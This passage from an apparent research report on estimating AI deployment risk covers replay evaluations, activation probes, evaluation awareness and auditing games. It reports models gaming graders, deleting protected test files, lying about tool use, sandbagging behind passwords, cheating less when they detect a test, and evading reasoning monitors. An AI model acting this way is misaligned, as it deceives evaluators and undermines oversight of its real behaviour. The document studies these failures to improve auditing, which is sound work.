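Averaging over sampled requests does not help much with failures that are rare in deployment. To estimate a failure rate to within half its true value, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs to see about 15 failures. That takes about 140 requests if the failure rate is 1 in 10, but about 1.5 million if it is 1 in 100,000.

The auditor must also recognise the harm. A coding assistant might leave a security flaw in a program that appears to work, and the scorer would record a loss of 0. If the scorer detects only half the failures in the running example, the average settles at 0.05 instead of 0.1, however many requests the auditor collects. The same scorer would produce 0.05 again after release, so a forecast can match the later measurement while both are wrong.

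Finally, the average describes the period the requests came from. If a new customer later sends mostly trigger inputs, the risk could rise from 0.1 to nearly 1 without any change to the model.

### Substitutes for real samples

An auditor without real requests might use a proxy distribution that resembles them. Srivastava notes that if the proxy is within total variation distance τ of the deployment distribution, using it adds a bias of at most τL. With τ = 0.03 and L = 1, for example, a proxy could contain triggers in 7% of inputs instead of 10%, and the estimated risk would approach 0.07. More samples reduce the random error but not this bias.

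The bound helps only if the auditor knows τ, which is hard to establish without real requests to compare with the proxy. The bound can also be too loose for rare harms, because a bias of 0.001 could hide a failure that occurs once in every 1,000 requests.

Another substitute is to keep the test inputs but weight each one by its probability in deployment divided by its probability under evaluation. In the running example, a trigger gets a weight of 0.1/0.001 = 100, and any other input gets a weight of about 0.9. The expected result is correct because triggers then have a total weight of 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, which is their share in deployment.

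Individual estimates can be far off, though. In 86% of tests with 150 inputs, no trigger appears and the estimate is 0. If one appears, the estimate is 100/150, or 0.67. The auditor would need roughly 15,000 test inputs to get within 0.05 of the true risk, compared with about 140 real requests. If the test distribution contains no triggers at all, the estimate is always 0 and reweighting cannot recover the risk. To set the weights, the auditor also has to know how common triggers are in real use.

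### Several environments at once

A model may serve many groups of users, each with its own distribution of requests. Wu and colleagues, who proved the theorem about Boolean circuits, also study how many queries an auditor needs to estimate the model's risk on all of these distributions at once.

Testing k environments separately takes about k times as many queries as testing one, apart from a logarithmic factor. Wu and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method does much better. In their example, each environment has a single input that no other environment uses, so testing one gives no information about the others. Finding just the highest risk among these environments takes as many queries.

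If the environments overlap, one sample can serve them all. The auditor draws requests from a shared distribution q and, for each environment, weights the scores by p(z)/q(z), where p(z) is the probability of request z in that environment. Large weights make the estimate less stable. The χ² divergence measures this:

χ²(p‖q) = average over requests from q of (p(z)/q(z) − 1)².

It is 0 when p and q are identical. The χ²-radius, V, is the smallest value that the auditor can achieve for the worst-served environment by choosing q well:

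V = min over q of (max over environments i of χ²(pᵢ‖q)).

The squared weights average 1 + χ²(p‖q), which limits the variance of the weighted scores. To guard against a few very large weights, the auditor divides the sample into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed is at most of order

(1 + V) × ln(k/η) / ε_R².

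Suppose a model serves a hospital and a school. Writing tasks make up 80% of requests at both. The other 20% are medical questions at the hospital and homework questions at the school. The auditor mixes the two equally, so the shared distribution has 80% writing tasks, 10% medical questions and 10% homework questions. For the hospital, the weights are 1 for writing, 2 for medicine and 0 for homework.

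Suppose that, in 1,000 requests from this mixture, the model fails on 8 writing tasks, 10 medical questions and 1 homework question. The estimated risk is (8 + 2 × 10)/1,000 = 0.028 for the hospital and (8 + 2 × 1)/1,000 = 0.010 for the school. Both estimates use the 800 writing tasks.

For either environment, 1 + χ² is 0.8²/0.8 + 0.2²/0.1 = 1.2. The best mixture has slightly fewer writing tasks and lowers this to 1.17, so V is about 0.17. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shared sample needs about 1.2 times as many requests as a test of one environment, while separate tests need twice as many. If the hospital and school had no requests in common, V would be 1 and sharing would not reduce the number of requests needed. With ten customers who each have 80% of requests in common and 20% of their own, an equal mixture needs about 2.8 times as many requests as a test of one customer, while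 separate tests need ten times as many.

Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order V/ε_R² for methods that draw independently from a fixed q. The bound assumes that no environment gives some very rare requests far more weight than q does. Whether it holds without this assumption is an open question. The dependence on ln k is unavoidable for some families of environments, even if the auditor adapts.

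The theorem assumes that the auditor knows every environment's distribution. In the example, three percentages are enough because the writing tasks are the same at both places. But if the hospital's software attached a code to its writing tasks and that code triggered a failure, an auditor who treated the two sets of writing tasks as interchangeable would use the wrong weights and underestimate the hospital's risk.

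### Replaying production conversations

Developers can test a new model before release on real requests that users sent to earlier models. Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll of OpenAI described evaluations of this kind in December 2025. A larger study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, followed in June 2026.

An AI grader checks the new model's replies to past conversations for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about tool use. The share of replies showing each kind is the forecast of its rate after release, and the same grader later measures the real rate. About 700,000 of the study's conversations were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of three earlier models.

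*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026), a shorter account of this work, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

Replay was good at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Across three launches, rates of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases, and replay got the direction right in 12. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that caused trouble for earlier models, got 7 right. However, the researchers analysed two of the three launches after the fact.

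The results for GPT-5.4 are less impressive, because replay did only about as well overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replay was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. One reason is that many rates barely changed between the two models. Replay had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

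The researchers registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They improved the method after the release and registered new forecasts on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. Later they corrected errors in the figures for the two rival methods. In the corrected analysis, replay beat the existing tests on average (p = 0.047), but the researchers say this should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts registered before the release did not significantly beat either rival.

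The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. This error of 0.0003 would be negligible by the absolute standard in the averaging formula, but it is serious for a developer deciding whether a rare behaviour needs fixing.

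To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from the real rates had to come from the replay set-up or from chance. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect set-up, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was a mismatch between the replay software and the software that handles real traffic, which they have since corrected.

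Replay can also turn up problems that nobody was looking for. The researchers found that an automated search of replayed conversations would have discovered calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, so this is a single success on a problem they already knew about.

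Anthropic used a related method in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, testing for destructive behaviour by resampling transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's findings, the new model was less destructive on this test than Claude Opus 4.6. Such a comparison can rank two models without showing how often either would do damage in real use. In a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic discusses the difficulty of building evaluations that predict real-world behaviour.

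### Data for outside auditors

Outside evaluators generally cannot get production conversations, because companies usually cannot share private chats. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether the public dataset WildChat could replace them. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for agreeing to publication. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, replayed about 100,000 of these conversations through five of the company's models and compared the results with private data.

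The public WildChat conversations gave rough forecasts. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, these were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. Individual forecasts could be much further off, with 95% across all five models falling within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. WildChat revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though the original conversations came from older models.

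Errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out longer tasks. WildChat has few such conversations. About two thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Outside auditors usually can't see a model's raw reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. A grader who reads only a confident answer may be unable to tell that the model had doubts.

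Public data lets outsiders compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll put 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. Petri uses invented scenarios designed to draw out serious misbehaviour, so the agreement might mean that ordinary chats reveal something about serious risks. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest a less encouraging explanation, that common faults such as making things up may drive both scores.

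A firm that runs a product on another company's model has its own users' requests and could give them to an auditor. The auditor could use them to estimate how the model behaves in that product, but not in the model's other uses.

### How the sample can mislead

Privacy rules limit which conversations developers can study. OpenAI used only ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and all traffic from other companies' products. If the triggers in the running example came only from those products, the sample would contain none. A filter that removes personal details could also delete a trigger, for example by mistaking a product's trigger code for an account number, and the model would then behave safely when the conversation was replayed.

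A company could also select conversations to make its model look safe. If it removed every request that contained a trigger, the remaining requests would be at total variation distance 0.1 from real use, and the bias would be 0.1, which is the whole risk. A subtler method is to choose a period when the model misbehaved less. In OpenAI's data, misbehaviour rates typically varied more within one model's deployment than they changed from one model to the next.

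To make it harder for the company to choose which requests the auditor sees, the auditor could require it to publish a hash of every logged request. The auditor would then pick requests at random. The company could no longer choose the sample after learning what the auditor wanted, but it could still leave requests out of the log. The auditor would need another record of the traffic, such as customers' own logs, to detect that.

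Samples of a new model's behaviour in real use exist only after release, when its failures have already reached users. The 738 requests in the first calculation include about 74 failures. That might be acceptable for rude replies, but not for instructions for building a weapon. A limited release exposes fewer people, though its early users may differ from later ones.

After releasing a model, a company can first check the conversations where failures seem most likely. OpenAI has AI judges search past conversations for signs that a user's mood is getting worse, and finds that conversations with these signs are about twice as likely to contain misaligned behaviour. This search would miss harms that don't upset the user, such as a wrong answer they believe.

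Replaying past conversations avoids exposing users to the new model, but people may use a more capable model for different tasks. OpenAI's method generates only one new reply per conversation, so it doesn't show how users would respond or where the conversation would go next. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

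Tool calls are harder to replay than text. A coding agent may make hundreds of them, reading files or contacting websites that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore had a second language model imitate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 records of its employees' work with coding agents.

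The simulation improved when the second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. Another model tried to pick the real session over the simulated one. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But this test only measures how realistic the sessions look to one model. A hidden trigger might depend on something the simulation gets wrong, such as the current date or a live server's exact response, and would then activate only in real use.

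## Reading the parameters and activations

An auditor who can see more than a model's answers may find signs of a failure before it appears in any answer. Companies can grant this access in several forms, which allow different kinds of tests.

### Forms of deeper access

At each step in writing an answer, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. An auditor who sees these probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular harmful sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, as Jones and colleagues did for their forecasts. If the sentence has 20 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of one half, the whole sentence has a probability of about one in a million. The auditor can also use the probabilities to attack the model, by repeatedly changing one word of a prompt and keeping the change if it makes the harmful sentence more likely.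 Casper and colleagues list this among the methods that are possible with grey-box access but not with black-box access.

Many recent models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy statement from an organisation that tests models for deception, describes reading the raw text as a primary way to find out whether a model has recognised a test. The text can also help an auditor judge whether a deceptive act was deliberate. An auditor who can edit the chain of thought and have the model continue from the edited version can test whether a particular piece of reasoning changes what the model does.

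A model's chain of thought may leave out what matters. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi concludes from Google's safety report that this model can often evade a monitor that reads its reasoning, although doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

Access to activations lets an auditor look for information that never appears in the model's output. For each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called activations. One way to build a probe is to run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether they mention a test, and subtract one set's average activations from the other's. Suppose each list held only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for prompts that mention a test and (1, 1) for those that don't, giving a difference of (2, 0). To score a new prompt, the auditor multiplies each of its activations by the corresponding number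 in the difference and adds the results, so activations of (2.8, 5) score 5.6. The midpoint between the two averages scores 4, so a probe with its threshold there would classify the new prompt as mentioning a test.

The auditor can also steer the model by adding the difference to its activations or subtracting it from them. A probe shows only that a pattern is present. If suppressing the pattern changes the model's behaviour, and suppressing unrelated patterns has no such effect, the pattern probably influences that behaviour.

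Gradients help an auditor search for inputs that cause failures. A gradient shows how a small change to each part of the input would affect the probability of a chosen output. One calculation covers every part of the input, whereas an auditor with only output probabilities has to try the changes one by one. Casper and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks more efficient than black-box ones, and more reliable at finding unusual failures. But gradients can't guide the search if the output stays the same as the input gets closer to one that causes a failure. For example, if the model checks for an exact password, an almost correct password gets the same answer as a random one. Cryptography can also hide a trigger, even from someone who has the code.

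With fine-tuning access, the auditor can train the model further on a small set of examples. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still contain the knowledge, and a little training on similar answers can bring it out. This can also work on a password-locked model, because the auditor changes the parameters instead of searching for the password. The auditor then has to check that the training didn't teach the model the ability, for example by giving the same training to a model known to lack it. The auditor also can't use the altered model's answers to measure how often the deployed model fails.

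An auditor can do all of this without a copy of the parameters. A company can run the auditor's programs on its own servers and return the results, an arrangement Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access.

### A theorem about probes

Srivastava proposes a way to estimate deployment risk with a probe that reports whether an input is a trigger. The probe's sensitivity is the share of triggers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other inputs that it correctly leaves unflagged. He defines the probe's quality as

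γ = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

A perfect probe has a γ of 1, and a probe that flags inputs at random has a γ of 0.

The auditor runs the probe on real requests and counts how many it flags. This share, F, includes false alarms and leaves out missed triggers. On average

F = δγ + (1 − specificity),

so the auditor can recover the share of triggers with

estimated δ = (F − (1 − specificity)) / γ.

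Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, which makes γ 0.8. In the running example, 1,000 real requests contain about 100 triggers. The probe flags 90 of these and 90 of the other 900 requests, so F is 0.18. The formula then gives (0.18 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.1, which matches the actual trigger rate.

To turn this into a risk, the auditor also needs the average loss on triggers and on other inputs. The probe doesn't separate the two perfectly, so Srivastava starts with the average loss among flagged inputs, A₁, and among unflagged inputs, A₀, and corrects them:

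trigger loss = (specificity × A₁ − (1 − specificity) × A₀) / γ

other loss = (sensitivity × A₀ − (1 − sensitivity) × A₁) / γ.

His theorem states that the resulting risk estimate is within ε_R of the truth, with a probability of failure of at most η, if the auditor has at least

m = 18/(γ²ε_R²) × ln(12/η)

deployment samples and as many evaluation samples. The 18 comes from dividing the allowed error. The share of triggers and the two losses each get a third of it. Each loss depends on two averages, so each average gets a sixth, and dividing by γ magnifies any error in them. Hoeffding's inequality then supplies the rest of the formula.

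The trigger rate ε does not appear in the formula, and Srivastava concludes that probing bypasses the barrier that black-box auditors face. But with γ = 0.8 and ε_R = η = 0.05, the formula requires about 61,700 samples of each kind, whereas averaging the losses on real requests, without a probe, takes 738.

### Checking the theorem

The theorem has a more serious problem than the resources it requires. The check below is not Srivastava's, and no reviewer has looked at it, but it takes only arithmetic.

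Suppose first that the losses come from the same 1,000 real requests. The probe flags 180, and half of them are triggers, so A₁ is an equal mixture of the trigger loss and the other loss. Of the 820 unflagged requests, 10 are triggers, so A₀ is about 1.2% trigger loss and 98.8% other loss. Srivastava's correction should remove the mixing and leave only the trigger loss. Its average value is in fact

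0.56 × trigger loss + 0.44 × other loss.

In the running example, the true losses are 1 and 0, but the formulas give about 0.56 and −0.05. The estimated risk is then 0.1 × 0.56 − 0.9 × 0.05, or about 0.012 using the unrounded losses. The true risk is 0.1, so the error is 0.088, which is larger than the 0.05 that the theorem allows. Collecting more samples would not reduce this error.

The mistake is in the proof that the loss estimates are unbiased. The proof multiplies A₁ by the share of inputs that the probe flags and A₀ by the share that it doesn't, but the estimator contains neither factor. The last line of the proof also drops a factor of δ.

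Putting the missing factors back gives correct formulas:

trigger loss = (specificity × F × A₁ − (1 − specificity) × (1 − F) × A₀) / (γδ)

other loss = (sensitivity × (1 − F) × A₀ − (1 − sensitivity) × F × A₁) / (γ(1 − δ)).

These return 1 and 0 in the example. The auditor then multiplies the first by δ and the second by 1 − δ and adds them to get the risk. Both δ and γ cancel, which leaves

risk = F × A₁ + (1 − F) × A₀.

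The corrected estimate is the plain average loss over all requests, flagged or not, so the probe contributes nothing to it.

The theorem, however, uses losses from evaluation inputs, where triggers are 100 times rarer, so Srivastava's original formulas give a risk estimate of about 0.0001. The corrected formulas don't help much, because they require the auditor to divide by the share of triggers among evaluation inputs. The true share is 0.001, but even with 61,700 inputs the probe's estimate of it has a standard error of 0.0015, so the estimate could easily be zero or negative. Reducing that standard error to a tenth of the true share would take about 14 million inputs, so the number of samples needed does depend on ε.

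### What a probe can add

The theorem's first step, which estimates how common triggers are in real use, is sound. That step is enough to estimate the risk if the auditor already knows that every trigger causes a loss of 1 and nothing else causes any loss. With γ = 0.8, about 1,153 real requests give an estimate within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Plain averaging needs only 738 requests, but it also requires someone to grade the answers.

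A probe can also help the auditor choose which answers to grade. In the running example, one evaluation input in 1,000 is a trigger. Among the inputs flagged by a probe with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, one in 112 is a trigger. For a 95% chance of seeing a failure, the auditor has to grade answers to about 335 flagged inputs, compared with 2,995 random inputs. The auditor still has to run the probe on about 3,300 inputs to find that many flagged ones, so the probe reduces only the grading, which is valuable if a human expert has to read each answer. With a specificity of 0.99, the auditor would have to grade only about 35 answers.

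The most important use of a model's activations is to detect harms that a grader can't recognise from the answer, such as a security flaw in a program that appears to work. A probe for the internal state that accompanies such flaws might flag the program for closer inspection.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report on the model's tests) describes a training task that the model had to complete without macros. The model used macros anyway and added to its script an unused variable indicating that it had used none. Anthropic applied an activation verbaliser, a tool that turns activations into short written descriptions. One description of this step was "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". The model's own text did not mention being graded. Anthropic did not test whether the hidden reasoning about a grader caused the behaviour.

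In another task the model deleted a test file it was not supposed to change. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to grading on about 10% of the tokens. A sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into separate features, detected rule-breaking but nothing about a grader. Anthropic tends to trust the verbaliser here and suspects that its autoencoders were too small to learn the relevant feature. An auditor with only the autoencoder would have seen no sign of a grader.

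Anthropic reports a similar finding about Claude Mythos 5 in its June 2026 system card. When that model takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, its internals indicate that it recognises them as transgressive.

An auditor needs examples of triggers to build an accurate probe for them, but often has none. Examples of tests are much easier to write, so evaluation awareness is one of the states developers have studied most with these tools.

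### How often models recognise a test

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic first removed audit transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned testing or monitoring. It then used a language model to check the replies for verbalised awareness, where Mythos Preview writes that it may be in a test. To look for unverbalised awareness, Anthropic applied the verbaliser to the activations just before each reply.

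Of the model's replies, 83.0% had no sign of awareness, 9.4% had ambiguous signs and 7.6% had clear signs. According to hugobowne, in *Evaluation Awareness*, that 7.6% consists of 6.5% with only unverbalised awareness, 0.8% with only verbalised awareness and 0.3% with both. An auditor who could read only the text would have missed about six in seven of the clear cases.

These percentages depend heavily on what is counted. Anthropic found some unverbalised awareness in 28.7% of individual conversations and in more than half of complete investigations. The second figure may be inflated because some investigations ended with a "debrief" that discussed the evaluation more openly.

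As a control, Anthropic applied the same method to about 2,700 replies from its employees' real coding sessions and found signs of awareness in seven (about 0.3%). Even if all seven were false alarms, the same false-alarm rate in audits would be too low to explain the 6.8% found there. Anthropic cautions that false alarms might be more common in real situations with higher stakes. The control doesn't show how many cases the verbaliser misses. If it caught only half of them, the correction from the probe theorem would put the true rate at about 13%.

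Anthropic also built a probe from invented prompts, half of which presented the situation as a test. It called the probe "somewhat noisy", and the probe's results correlated only weakly with the verbaliser's. Both tools gave a strong signal in some transcripts. In one, the model refused to help buy highly enriched uranium and discussed the dangers of nuclear proliferation. It did not mention a test, but the verbaliser's output described the exchange as a safety evaluation.

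Later models show more awareness, though the measurements differ too much to form a single series. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review each audit transcript and a judge score it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached this score, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% is not comparable with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which is a share of replies rather than transcripts.

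Different methods can also disagree about the same model. thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that, by one measure, Claude Opus 4.8 verbalised awareness more often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Data from Anthropic's Petri tool suggested the opposite, but Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong.

Some Chinese models, like some American ones, can detect safety tests. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

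### Whether it changes what they do

A model could recognise every test and still behave as it does in real use. For estimating deployment risk, the effect of this recognition on the model's behaviour matters more than how often the model recognises a test.

Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's model o3 to test whether reasoning about being in a test changes its behavior. They measured how often o3 took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. According to Apollo Research, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed reasoning about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted it. The starting rates differ, so the two changes can't be combined into one effect, but both suggest that this reasoning reduces covert actions. Because the researchers edited the reasoning directly, the results are stronger evidence of a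 cause than a correlation would be. An auditor who saw only o3's answers could not have run this experiment, because it requires access to the chain of thought.

Steering allows a similar experiment when the awareness is not in the text. Anthropic did this with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It derived three directions from matched prompts contrasting agents that did or didn't recognise a test, outputs that someone was or wasn't monitoring, and agents that did or didn't behave differently when observed. It then suppressed each direction during automated audits and, for comparison, suppressed irrelevant directions, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it.

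Suppressing any of the three made the model verbalise awareness less often and misbehave moderately more. The biggest change was that it helped more readily with harmful requests. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without it. Anthropic had to limit the steering to about a tenth of the typical size of the activations because stronger steering produced garbled or unusual output. Steering this weak may leave much of the awareness in place, so the experiment could underestimate how much awareness affects behaviour.

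An earlier result for Claude Opus 4.6 has the same limitation. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi reports that steering reduced verbalised awareness but had little effect on unverbalised awareness. He also quotes two explanations from Anthropic for the rise in misuse. The model may be more willing to help with harmful requests in real use than the tests suggest. Alternatively, asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model recognises a harmful request. It would then do the same with real users, and suppressing the question would make the model look worse than it is. Anthropic's experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

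Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI cites. They compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

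The models' success rate depended heavily on what their reasoning identified as the test's aim. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when it identified the aim as resisting malicious instructions hidden in the input. In the second case, they presumably failed more often because they treated the warning as one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real sessions only approximately, and that six models are a small sample.

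The largest reported effect comes from an experiment that needed only black-box access. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs. This fell to 7% after peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. An auditor whose test was as easy to recognise as the one with that line would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating rate by a factor of almost five. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

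thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's 43% and peralice's experiment therefore concern nearly the same system. The 43% already refers to cases where awareness seems to have shaped a choice, but it rests on a judge's reading of the evidence, and it doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. cheema objects that the system card says little or nothing about the direction or size of the effect. The evidence on Gemini 4 Argon is no clearer. Its evaluation awareness is much higher than before, and thezvi finds evidence both for and against an effect on the results.

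Apollo Research argues that evaluators must now assume that models are always aware of being tested and that this awareness materially affects every black-box result. As an evaluator, Apollo would benefit from deeper access, and its assumption goes further than the measurements support. Some scenarios in Anthropic's audits, such as those that threatened Mythos Preview with shutdown, produced especially high rates of unverbalised awareness, but Anthropic saw no obvious difference in the model's alignment scores on them. A narrower claim is better supported: the effect varies in size and even direction between models and tests, so an auditor can't correct for it without measuring it.

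### How a white-box audit can mislead

When a state is rare, most of a probe's alarms are false. Suppose a dangerous state occurs in one request in 100,000, and a probe has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.999. In a million requests, it raises about nine correct alarms and 1,000 false ones. A company could dismiss a real alarm as another false one, and an auditor with time to check only 50 alarms would probably see none of the nine.

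A probe may also respond to something other than the state it is meant to detect. Anthropic derived its test-awareness probe from prompts with phrases such as "this is a test". Such a probe might react to the wording itself, in which case it could activate on a student's question about an exam and miss a realistic test that never uses the word "test".

Small errors in a probe's measured accuracy can ruin the estimate of a rare state. Suppose the state occurs in 0.1% of requests, and the auditor believes that sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9. If the specificity in real use is 0.88, the corrected estimate will be about 2.6%, or 26 times the true rate. If it is 0.92, the estimate will be about −2.4%. The auditor usually measures accuracy on labelled test prompts, and it may differ on real requests. A company that controls the probe could also raise the probe's threshold after the auditor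 measures its accuracy. The probe would then flag fewer requests, and a correction based on the old accuracy would make the state look rarer than it is.

Checking one tool against another helps only if they make different mistakes. In Anthropic's audits, language models write scenarios, judge replies and interpret the verbaliser's descriptions. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that these evaluators come largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may only reflect a shared assumption.

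Apollo Research expects activations to be harder than answers to disguise through training. But if a developer trains a model against a particular probe, deliberately or not, the model may stop triggering the probe but still behave as badly as before.

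## What blind auditing experiments found

To test how well an audit method works, researchers need a model whose faults they already know. In an auditing game, one team trains a model, called a "model organism", to have a hidden property, and auditors try to find that property without being told what it is. The earlier theorems describe auditors who make the best possible use of what they see, whereas these games show how well people and AI agents do with limited time and imperfect tools.

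### A hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to keep this objective secret. They then asked teams of human researchers to audit the model without telling them its objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams detected it.

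Four teams are too few to show which tools made the difference, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the audit. An investigator agent, a language model that carries out an audit by itself, can start afresh as often as researchers like. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic gave such an agent the same challenge. The agent could chat with the model, search the model's training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. In one run, the interpretability tools led it to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and further checks confirmed this.

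A single agent found the hidden objective in only 13% of runs and tended to fixate on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Pooling can help this much even if no agent improves. Four independent agents with a 13% chance each would produce at least one correct answer 43% of the time, although combining their findings would still require telling correct answers from wrong ones.

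Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning the auditing game. This supports giving auditors more than a chat interface, but access to a model's internals is separate from access to its training data. Anthropic also developed its agents on the same game it used to test them, so their success rates may not carry over to other models.

### Models that hide what they can do

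A model that sandbags conceals its abilities during a test, so a developer might release it with too few safeguards. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic asked whether auditors could recognise such models without wrongly flagging others.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models. They password-locked two of them, training them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a particular string. Researchers can use the password to check that a model has an ability it isn't using. Each locked model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password on at least one test.

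Both locked models started as Llama-3.3-70B, and the red team trained them to imitate the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Cedar did this on many tasks unless the prompt began with a string of special tokens. Oak did it only on hacking challenges, and its password was harder to notice. Its abilities returned when the description of its tools used an indent of two spaces instead of four.

The blue team, also three or four people, first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes for deception. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could fine-tune the models on up to 16 correct demonstrations. For comparison, it also had Llama-3.1-8B, which it knew to be benign. The table shows the probability of sandbagging that the team gave each model.

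| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

To win, the team had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to both sandbagging models and at most 50% to every benign model, with evidence that the referee found clear. The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Taylor and colleagues think the team exaggerated its probabilities to meet the winning rule, so the figures are not reliable estimates of its confidence.

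An auditor who called all five models benign would have got three right. But five models are too few to measure skill, because someone guessing by coin toss would get at most one right 19% of the time.

In the first phase, the blue team relied mainly on prompting. It tried a range of system prompts, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses, and looked for improvements that a benign model shouldn't show. But benign models improved too, and Cedar improved less than Yew. Automated analysis of the transcripts also raised false alarms. One agent flagged Baobab's accuracy of 49.9% as suspicious because it was so close to 50%.

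Cedar's failures were common, unlike the triggers in the running example. The team missed these failures because Cedar's wrong answers looked like the genuine mistakes of a weaker model. More answers of the same kind would probably not have helped.

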